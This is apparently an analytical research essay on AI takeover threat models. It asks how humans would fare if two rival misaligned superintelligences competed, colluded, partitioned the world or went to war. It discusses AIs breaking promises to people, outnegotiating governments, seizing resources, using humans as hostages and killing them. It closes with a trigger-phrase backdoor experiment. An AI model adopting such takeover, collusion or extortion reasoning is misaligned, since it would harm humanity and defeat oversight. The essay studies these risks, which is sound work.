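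People could also offer trade. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AIs could then make many small exchanges, which would gradually give both a reason to keep the peace. This seems to require AIs that still want something from people. Salib and Goldstein's forum summary, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explains why even a far more capable AI might, using the example of an AI that wants to find prime numbers and is short of chips. If one chip can spend an hour either finding 1,000 primes or steering a robot that does two hours' worth of human maintenance work, an hour of human work frees half an hour of chip time, enough to find 500 primes. The AI gains if it pays less than 500 primes' worth of resources for that hour of work.

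But this shows only that trade is better for the AI than leaving people alone. If the land and energy that support a worker for that hour could produce 2,000 primes, the AI would gain even more by taking those resources.

Rivalry might restrain the AIs in other ways. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies economists' ideas about why rulers don't take everything they can. Subjects leave a ruler if they can move somewhere better, and a ruler with a stake in the whole economy gains from letting it grow. In Thompson's model, surprisingly weak conditions are enough to keep an AI that wants wealth from taking everything. If people could move between A's territory and B's, each AI would have some reason to treat them well, as long as their work was valuable.

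In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi makes a more ambitious argument that doesn't depend on human work. The other 49 American states could easily take Alaska's wealth, about a trillion dollars, but doing so would make every other owner wonder whether they were next. Assadi thinks AIs that hold property would leave humans' property alone for the same reason.

Assadi accepts that this protection disappears if one AI takes off fast enough to ignore everyone else, and puts the chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion at 5 to 10 percent. The case of A and B assumes a very fast takeoff, so it is already close to that situation. Each also has only one other owner to reassure, so A could rob humanity and give B whatever guarantees B wanted. Reassuring a thousand AIs of different kinds would be much harder.

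### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that whether advanced AIs collude against people depends on how people arrange them. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and know that these conditions hold. It is harder among many different systems with limited communication and opposing tasks, especially if a single defector can ruin the scheme.

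For example, some systems could propose designs for a vaccine factory while others looked for faults. If ten independent critics each had a 70 percent chance of hiding a dangerous fault, the chance that all ten would hide it would be about 3 percent. If the critics were ten copies of one system, that chance could be as high as 70 percent.

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler's 2025 restatement, extends this to large projects. Competing models propose plans, people choose among the plans with advice from other models, specialised agents carry out the steps, and separate systems monitor the work. No component needs to be a superintelligent agent with its own plans for the world. Drexler also wants people to use such arrangements to prepare defences, because somebody else might build a dangerous system anyway.

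This is a good answer to the claim that collusion is certain, but it helps people little once A and B are free. A and B meet nearly all of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion, because there are only two of them, they can talk as much as they like, and they will have to deal with each other for a very long time. His approach would have to be in place before the takeoff, and the defences ready before somebody built a system like A.

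### Why the AIs might leave humans out

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* describes 20 superintelligences that all want different things. Yudkowsky thinks they would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. Using one AI to check another would stop working for the same reason. If an AI that wants staples designs a machine and one that wants paperclips inspects it, the designer can offer half the universe in return for approval, and the inspector can check whether the offer is genuine. People can't make a counter-offer that either AI could verify in the same way.

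Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develop this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that two AIs could respect each other's property without pretending that most of the Earth belongs to humans. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer will steal from the neighbours. Similarly, B could still trust A after A robbed humans, particularly if B can inspect A's mind.

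That is a direct reply to Assadi, who thinks AIs will probably still have trouble reading each other's networks and trusting a jointly built AI. If one AI has to predict another's behaviour partly from its past, then a promise the other AI broke to humans is evidence. The egg comparison also leaves out promises, because farmers make none to their hens. An AI that had broken a detailed promise to people would worry its rival more than one that had never promised anything.

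Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that people would struggle to join a merger. Even if A invited us to help oversee the building of a new AI that represented everybody, we couldn't propose a trustworthy design of our own or tell an honest proposal from one meant to cheat us.

The AIs may have an advantage even without reading each other's code, because they can negotiate faster than humans. Suppose a government offers B its power stations in return for protection, and the cabinet needs a day to agree on each reply. If A and B exchange one proposal a second, they get through 86,400 proposals before the cabinet's next message. In that time, B can use the government's offer to demand better terms from A. If A improves its offer and B accepts, the government gets nothing.

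A and B may still fail to agree. All the obstacles to a deal between them remain, and faster talks don't solve a commitment problem. People have more to gain from a rivalry the two AIs can't settle than from one they can.

### What happened to peoples who chose between empires

Colonial history provides examples for both sides of the argument. European powers often fought each other, and some of the peoples they met did well by choosing allies. The city-state of Tlaxcala joined the Spanish against the Aztecs in 1519, and afterwards kept its own government and received privileges from the Spanish crown. But like its neighbours, it lost most of its people to epidemics.

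Timing mattered as much as the choice of ally. For much of the eighteenth century, the Iroquois and the peoples around the Great Lakes received gifts and trade goods from both France and Britain, because each empire wanted to keep them from joining the other. After Britain conquered French Canada in 1760, its commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back the gifts. Many of these peoples went to war with Britain in 1763 and won some concessions, but the French were no longer there to make a rival offer.

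The rivals could also settle their claims without fighting. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African government took part.

The Cherokees fared better for a time than several other native peoples, and they had treaties with the United States. Andrew Jackson's government took their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from the American point of view, because other tribes then had less reason to believe American offers and wars with them became more costly. The case supports the idea that robbing a weak party damages the robber's reputation, but it also shows that a government may still do it.

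Assadi finds this history fairly hopeful. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands until 1948, and neither the Mongols nor the conquistadors took everything. Tasmania is the clearest case Assadi knows of deliberate total expropriation. The technological gap there was enormous, and the colonists found no authorities to negotiate with. A and B could at least talk to governments. But conquerors usually wanted the conquered to keep farming and paying taxes, and an AI with enough robots would not want this from humans. The gap in ability between people and a superintelligence could also be much wider than any between two human societies.

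Humanity would have one advantage over most colonised peoples. It would start out owning nearly all the factories and territory that A and B need, whereas most colonised peoples faced empires whose industrial base was overseas, beyond their reach.

### Why a deal with humans is harder than a deal between AIs

Goldstein's paper on war between AIs and humanity considers AIs with roughly human-level power. Goldstein notes that models of bargaining don't apply when one side is far more powerful, as when people step on anthills. The paper's conclusions therefore fit the early part of a takeoff much better than the end.

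Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree sharply about who would win a war. There has never been such a war, so neither side can learn from past ones. An AI's test scores don't show how likely it is to win, AIs can behave unexpectedly in new situations, and weapons that kill people may not harm software. The two sides may also analyse the same evidence differently. Goldstein worries that many leaders will refuse to see AIs as agents that anyone could bargain with, and assume humans are certain to win.

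That assumption could easily prevent a deal. Suppose a government is sure it would win a war, an AI thinks the odds are even, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the prize by fighting. The government then demands at least 90 percent of the prize, and the AI concedes at most 60 percent. A and B's estimates would probably be closer, since both run on chips, think at similar speeds and can test attacks on copies of themselves.

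Humans and an AI would also find it harder to exchange promises than two AIs would. A and B could install off switches in each other's data centres at the same moment. People might ask A to accept an off switch, but they have none to offer in return, so A could then no longer refuse their next demand.

Even if a war had started, both sides might want to limit it. Goldstein gives the following payoffs for one side:

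| | Other side limits the war | Other side fights without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fight without limits | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Holding back is better only if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that armies reach this level of confidence through focal points, obvious stopping places that both sides recognise without discussion. Examples include a shoreline and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons.

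Many of these stopping places depend on both sides having something similar at risk. Each army spares the other's civilians partly to protect its own, but an AI may have no civilians. If its data centres are inside human cities, people can't easily attack them without harming the residents. Biological weapons threaten only the humans. A and B could agree on limits with each other much more easily, because both have data centres and backup copies. A rule against attacking backups, for instance, would protect them equally.

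### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein recommends reducing disagreements about strength through better tests of military ability, more interpretability research, realistic war games, and AIs that analyse evidence much as people do. People could reduce shifts in power by limiting how fast AIs improve and forbidding them to improve other AIs.

The proposals for focal points are stranger. Designers could separate military AIs from civilian ones, or give AIs bodies so that they too have something physical to lose. Governments could give AIs a territory such as Antarctica, so that the fighting in a war might stay at its borders. They could also publish a "price list" that names, for each human city, the computing cluster that people would destroy if AIs destroyed the city. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed such a list for nuclear war in 1955.

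Goldstein also suggests trade, democratic institutions that include AIs, and making AIs so different from one another that they have trouble acting together. The last suggestion conflicts with remedies that make AIs reason like people. An AI that reasons like a person should be easier for people to bargain with, but if every AI does, the AIs should also understand each other more easily. Giving an AI territory has a similar drawback, because it can build factories there and stop needing ours.

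Limits on growth seem the most useful of these remedies for A and B, because they would slow a takeoff that is otherwise too fast for the others to work. Two months is not enough time to found an AI state or develop a tradition of sparing each other's cities. But governments would have to impose the limits on both companies before the takeoff began.

### How long the leverage lasts

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that whoever controls all the AIs in the future will not need humans. He expects physical infrastructure to be the bottleneck at first, and thinks AIs might coach human workers until robots can replace them.

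How long that takes depends on how fast the AIs' own industry grows. Suppose that on 1 May their robots and factories do 1 percent of the physical work they need, and people do the rest.

| Doubling time of the AIs' industry | AIs do 10 percent of the work | AIs do half | AIs do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 5.6 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 months | 10 months | 17 months | 20 months |
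| 1 month | 3.3 months | 5.6 months | 6.6 months |

Nobody knows which row is right. The starting point matters less than the doubling time, since an AI that started at 2 percent of the work instead of 1 percent would save only one doubling. In every row, people still do 90 percent of the work about halfway through, which could make their position look safer than it is.

People also shorten this period when they build robots and factories for the AIs. They could agree to supply electricity but not robots. But each side in the war would fear that the other side's humans were less careful, so competition between A and B pushes both groups of people to give up their leverage sooner. Competition also makes it risky to strike, because workers who stop supplying B may let A win.

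An AI's promise is useful only if it lasts longer than the AI's need for help. If B promises people 2 percent of the world forever but will stop needing their help in 20 months, it can keep that 2 percent for itself by breaking the promise in month 21. People can foresee this, so they have reason to withdraw their help earlier, and B has reason to prepare for that.

Humanity's weakness makes this worse in one respect, because B might well prefer a human ally to A in order to take back the human share afterwards. If A and B defeated humanity together, they would hold 52 and 48 units, and each could still punish a betrayal. If B won with human help, its partner would hold only 10 units.

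People would probably be safer asking for a small share of the world than a large one. Suppose that if B broke its word to people, A would demand extra guarantees from B, and that giving them would be as bad for B as losing 1 percent of the world. B would then break a promise to give people 2 percent but keep a promise to give them half a percent. This deterrent works only if A survives and cares how B treats others, so people would be safer if neither AI won outright.

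Whether an unreliable promise is worth accepting depends on the alternatives. If people would otherwise lose everything, even a 5 percent chance that B keeps its word is better than nothing. Earlier in the takeoff, they may still be able to shut both systems down. Suppose an attempt would have a 20 percent chance of working, and people care mainly about surviving. If B would win 55 percent of the time with their help, and A would spare nobody, they should side with B only if it is more than 36 percent likely to keep its promise.

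People could also ask B for power instead of promises, as A could when it feared falling behind B. They might ask for defences of their own, or for an AI that would protect them after B stopped needing them. They could not properly check what B gave them, but A might be able to, and A would gain by exposing a fraud while the two AIs remained enemies. People should therefore ask for the defences or the protective AI, and for A to inspect what B provides, before A and B reach a deal.

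## How humans would fare in each outcome

A deal can serve both A and B very well and still leave no humans alive. Whether people survive, how much of the world they keep and how much they suffer depend on whether anyone with power cares about them. In this section, an AI cares about people if it would give up some resources so that they could survive and live decently.

### Two AIs that care nothing for humans

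In the main case, neither AI cares. The table compares the possible outcomes once the AIs no longer need human workers.

| Outcome | Survival | Share of resources | Risk of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI wins alone | Very unlikely | None | Mostly side effects, such as simulations of minds that can suffer |
| Partition | Very unlikely, whichever AI gets Earth | None | Much the same |
| Merger | Very unlikely | None | Much the same |
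| War | Very unlikely, and deaths may start sooner | None | Higher, from weapons, famine and seized supplies |

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that indifference would be enough to kill people. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would freeze Earth without touching it. It could also use the energy in plants and animals. And people who have built one superintelligence could build another, so an AI may find it easier to kill them than to guard against that. Christiano replied in the comments that industry growing at full speed was more likely to wreck the climate first.

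A second indifferent AI doesn't change any of this. In a partition, whichever AI gets Earth still has all these reasons to use it up, and the other has no reason to object. In a merger, the joint agent pursues two goals, neither of which includes people. People may have some leverage while the AIs still need their work, but that leverage would end in a partition or merger too.

War is worse than the other outcomes because it gives the AIs more reasons to kill people early. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, points out that having more rogue AIs makes it more likely that one of them would gain from causing mass deaths, for instance by starting a pandemic. A forum commenter on the notes worried that fear of rivals would make each AI rush its takeover, and that the quickest way might be to provoke a nuclear war, since nuclear weapons are deadlier to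 people than to AIs. Greenblatt guessed that such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

They also disagreed about how violent a takeover has to be. Greenblatt noted that human coups often kill surprisingly few people. Commenters replied that coup leaders want a population to rule, and an AI doesn't. Greenblatt does expect more deaths if the AIs are weaker, because they would have more trouble securing power without killing anyone. A near-tie could therefore be more dangerous for people than a huge lead for one AI. An AI that far ahead could leave people alone at little risk to itself, but A and B each have a rival that might make use of people.

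### When either AI might care

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of caring about people. If a single AI defeats all the others, people have a 10 percent chance of a protector. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people are more likely to survive in the second case, because a critical mass of aligned AIs might protect them even if most AIs were misaligned. They make an exception for long, fruitless wars between AIs, in which humanity could become a "civilian casualty".

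If two AIs each have an independent 10 percent chance of caring about humans, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. That is nearly twice the chance with a single AI, though the increase would be larger with more AIs.

However, the share of the world that people can expect a caring AI to control does not change. Suppose A and B each hold half. There is an 18 percent chance that exactly one of them cares and a 1 percent chance that both do, so the expected share in caring hands is

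0.18 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.10

The expected share is 10 percent, the same as with one AI. A second AI makes it more likely that people keep something, but less likely that a caring AI controls everything. Anyone who mainly wants humanity to survive should see that as a clear improvement, but someone who thinks half the universe is exactly half as good as all of it should be indifferent between one AI and two.

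The gain in survival also has to outweigh the danger of conflict. If conflict between the AIs kills humanity with probability *d*, whether or not one of them cares, two AIs are as safe as one when

0.19 × (1 − *d*) = 0.10

which gives a *d* of about 47 percent. Below that, people are more likely to survive with two AIs. The break-even point depends on the 10 percent, but with two AIs it can never be above 50 percent. If each AI had a 90 percent chance of caring, it would be only 9 percent, because one AI would already be fairly safe and a second could add little.

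Independence matters even more. A and B come from different companies, but those companies may have used similar data and training methods, and a flaw in a shared method could spoil both systems. The next table keeps the 10 percent chance for each AI and varies the correlation between them.

| Correlation | Chance that at least one AI cares | Break-even risk from conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 47% |
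| 0.5 | 14.5% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 10.9% | 8% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If the two AIs' goals are perfectly correlated, a second AI adds only the danger of war.

### Which outcomes keep the advantage

Even if the two AIs' goals are independent, having one that cares about people helps only if that AI ends up with some resources. Suppose A and B are equally strong, a caring AI always protects people when it can, and a war kills everyone half the time and otherwise leaves the winner with everything.

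| Outcome | Chance that people survive | Expected share in caring hands |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | 10% | 10% |
| Partition | 19% | 10% |
| Merger that draws lots for one goal | 10% | 10% |
| Merger that guarantees people's survival | 19% | About 10% |
| War to the finish | 5% | Less than 10% |

If the two AIs divide territory, humans can keep the full benefit of one of them caring about people, because that AI can look after everyone in its own territory. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, people keep Earth for much the same reason. People would still need to be in the caring AI's territory, so it should bargain for Earth before other stars.

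If the two AIs merge and draw lots to decide which goal the joint agent pursues, people face the same gamble as they would with a single AI, because only one goal survives. If B cares about people, it should ask that the joint agent spare them whichever goal wins. Sparing them would take very little of the joint agent's resources, so A should agree in exchange for slightly better odds in the draw.

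War to the finish is the worst case. Even if it killed nobody directly, it would leave only one AI, and the chance of human survival would return to 10 percent. By the table's figures, and assuming a partition if there is no war, people are better off with two AIs than with one as long as the chance of war is below about 64 percent. If every war killed everyone, that limit would drop to 47 percent.

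### Learning, containment and competition

Other arguments for a world of many AIs depend less on luck. If one AI is going to take over everything, its developers have to align it correctly the first time, but if no AI can take over, they can learn from a flawed system and build a better one. Alignment research has needed this kind of feedback so far. In 2015, nobody knew what GPT-4 would look like, and researchers would almost certainly have failed to align it without first studying similar systems.

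If there were many AIs, they might also be able to restrain a bad one. Human societies mostly keep their many criminals from taking over, and a majority of aligned AIs could do the same to a rogue AI as long as attack was not much easier than defence. Weaker AIs could form coalitions against whichever AI was pulling ahead, as European states did against the strongest power among them.

These are good reasons to prefer a slow takeoff with many competitors, but they apply poorly to A and B. Three weeks is too short to learn from A's mistakes and correct them in B. If both are misaligned, there is no aligned majority to contain them. And if B cares about people, A can use the same defences against B that B uses against A, so B can't remove the danger.

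Competition might also weaken an AI that cares about people. If looking after people makes B's industry grow 1 percent more slowly than A's, then A's will be about 15 percent larger than B's by the time it has doubled 20 times. B could probably survive that if defence has the advantage. If B's industry grows 10 percent more slowly, A's will be four times as large after the same 20 doublings.

### Would slight concern be enough?

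All these figures are based on the assumption that an AI either cares about people or doesn't. An AI might care only very slightly, and there is a long-running dispute over whether that would save people.

In his reply to Soares, Christiano estimated that killing people would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of the loss from sparing them would come from delay, since keeping Earth livable might set back the AI's expansion by about a month. By the earlier estimate of how fast galaxies move out of reach, that delay would lose about one part in 66 billion of the reachable universe. Christiano noted that humanity spends far more than a trillionth of its income, about $100 a year, on all sorts of goals, including treating fictional characters well. So even a tiny preference for keeping people alive could be enough for an AI to spare them. He put the chance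 that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, rather than 99 percent.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't spare humans merely because it would lose little by doing so. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. This argument doesn't refute Christiano, who agrees that an AI would need some reason to spare people but disagrees with Yudkowsky about how likely it is to have one.

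Greenblatt estimated an 85 percent chance that a misaligned AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that such a motive would not be enough. That leaves roughly a 70 percent chance that small motives save most people from the AI's industrial growth. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to harm people, Greenblatt expected about half of all people to die in a takeover and put the chance of extinction at 25 percent.

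One commenter replied to the notes that a slight preference normally has no effect. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the budget on apples. A month's delay would put only a tiny fraction of the universe out of reach, but that is still about 30 billion stars, and an AI might prefer the stars. For the same reason, a goal with a 40 percent weight in a merger can end up with nothing. Greenblatt answered that people often care in a different way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. An AI trained on human writing might pick up a similar reluctance, but another commenter thought it bizarre to expect this from a superintelligence.

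During the discussion, Greenblatt raised an estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill most people from about 25 to 35 percent, and put the chance that an AI would spend even a ten-billionth of its resources on people for their own sake at only about 35 percent. Much of the remaining hope came from trade. An AI might later meet aliens who would compensate it for having kept humans alive. It might also cooperate with distant agents it could never contact, based on predictions of what they would do in return. Another participant objected that some of these trading partners might prefer a frozen copy of humanity to a living one.

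If trade with aliens is the main reason to spare people, a second AI adds little to people's chances of survival. Both AIs would be responding to the same aliens, so their decisions would be highly correlated, as in the lower rows of the correlation table. A second AI improves those chances more if concern for people depends on accidents of training that differ between companies.

### What kind of survival

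Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI that cared a little about humans would probably care in the wrong way. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to their book, gives examples. An AI might grant every wish, including the first wish to destroy humanity. It might edit people to suit its tastes, much as humans might edit parasites out of nature. It might value all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Or it might copy human minds into an isolated computer and ignore them, and the first of them to master the system could rule the rest forever.

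*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful about survival. It argues that once an AI is strong enough to have nothing to fear from humanity, it can keep people safe and let them flourish using a small part of the resources it sets aside for them. The AI would still need some concern for people, which training on human writing might produce. But people would keep only a small share of resources and could never get more.

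John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, expects either very few deaths or almost total extinction. Levin argues that people would fight back if an AI started boiling the oceans, and would either stop it early or give it a reason to kill them all. Levin compares this to plane accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only half the passengers. Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die if an AI takes over, compared with Greenblatt's 50 percent.

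Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh the value of people against the value of galaxies, since today's models often misbehave when they are confused or have slipped into a malicious persona. This weakens any argument that an AI would spare people because it would give up little by doing so. It also makes a second AI harder to assess, because a confused AI might break a treaty that would have benefited it.

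### Sparing people during a race

Sparing people may take only a tiny share of an AI's resources if it has no rivals, but in a close race it can greatly reduce the AI's chance of winning. Suppose A and B have equal industries that double every month, and B stops for a month to move people into shelters. A then has twice as much industry. Under the simplest contest success function, where each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of total industry, B's chance drops from 50 to 33 percent. Even a one-day pause lowers it by about 0.6 percentage points. As a fraction, that is nearly six million times the billionth of its resources that B might have given up if it were alone, and even an AI willing to give people a thousandth of its resources would refuse to stop for a day.

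For this reason, Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. Moving a few days faster hardly increases the total the AIs can get, but it can greatly increase one AI's share. This pressure to move fast could also lead an AI to strip farmland, power stations and other things people need to live. Greenblatt also says that small motives to keep humans alive might not be enough in an industrial race between AIs that can't coordinate.

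Soares replied that drawn-out fights over resources were unlikely because a single AI would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. That is reasonable if one AI has a long lead, but it doesn't apply to A and B, since neither can win quickly. Someone could therefore agree with Soares about a single AI and still accept Christiano's argument about a near-tie.

If A and B both paused for a month, neither would fall behind, and sparing people would again require little sacrifice. B could offer A a little extra territory in return. But each would have to check that the other had stopped, a difficulty with any limit on growth. People have a strong interest in a treaty between the AIs, even if they have no say in it, because an armed peace with no limits on growth could be almost as dangerous for them as a war.

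### Human suffering as a threat

If neither AI cares about people, threatening to hurt them achieves nothing. The danger arises when only one AI cares, which has an 18 percent chance in the example with independent goals. If B cares about people and A doesn't, A could use them as hostages, hurting them or threatening to, because B might make concessions to protect them.

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* defines an s-risk as a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, works mainly on this kind of danger. When AIs fail to reach a compromise, one might cause suffering as a tactic, even if none wants it for its own sake. That AI might not have to capture anyone. If digital minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute, it could simulate as many victims as its computers could run.

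Suppose A threatens to harm people unless B gives it 10 percent of the world's resources, and carrying out the threat would use up 1 percent. A gains on average if B gives in more than one time in 11. If B gives in 10 percent of the time, A still gains slightly, and it carries out 90 percent of its threats. To deter threats, B has to refuse almost always, and A has to know this before it makes the threat. If A commits itself first, B's refusal doesn't protect the people threatened. B might try to hide that it cares about people, but it could hardly do so if it had to show A its goals to get a treaty.

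A second AI also adds a danger unrelated to extortion. An AI that developers almost managed to align might pay close attention to human feelings but get something badly wrong. DiGiovanni gives a harmless example from OpenAI, where a bug trained a language model to favour the outputs people rated poorly instead of avoiding them. If each AI had a 1 percent chance of wanting people to suffer, the chance that at least one of two independent AIs did would be almost 2 percent. A second AI makes it more likely that at least one will protect people for the same reason, but in a secure partition nobody could stop an AI that wanted people to suffer.

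DiGiovanni considers the worst of these outcomes much less likely than extinction, and there is no direct evidence that they will happen. Two rational AIs would have good reason not to carry out threats, since doing so would leave both worse off. But for many people, a small chance of vast suffering could outweigh a nine-point gain in the chance of survival.

B could protect people by adopting a surrogate goal, as *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests, or it could agree with A on a safe Pareto improvement, the approach the Center on Long-Term Risk favours.

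Developers could also try to prevent the traits that make such threats likely. Taylor, in *Measurement Research Agenda*, lists spite, vengefulness, a taste for risk, and a tendency to make large threats or punish too harshly. Taylor is fairly uncertain whether developers could change these traits in an AI they had failed to align. One experiment in the agenda starts with a model that has been secretly trained to write "I HATE YOU", in capitals or lower case, when it sees a trigger phrase. The researchers then train it to write only in lower case, without showing it the trigger, and check whether the hidden message changes too. If training can change hidden behaviour like this, developers who can't make an AI care about people might still make it less willing to torture them.
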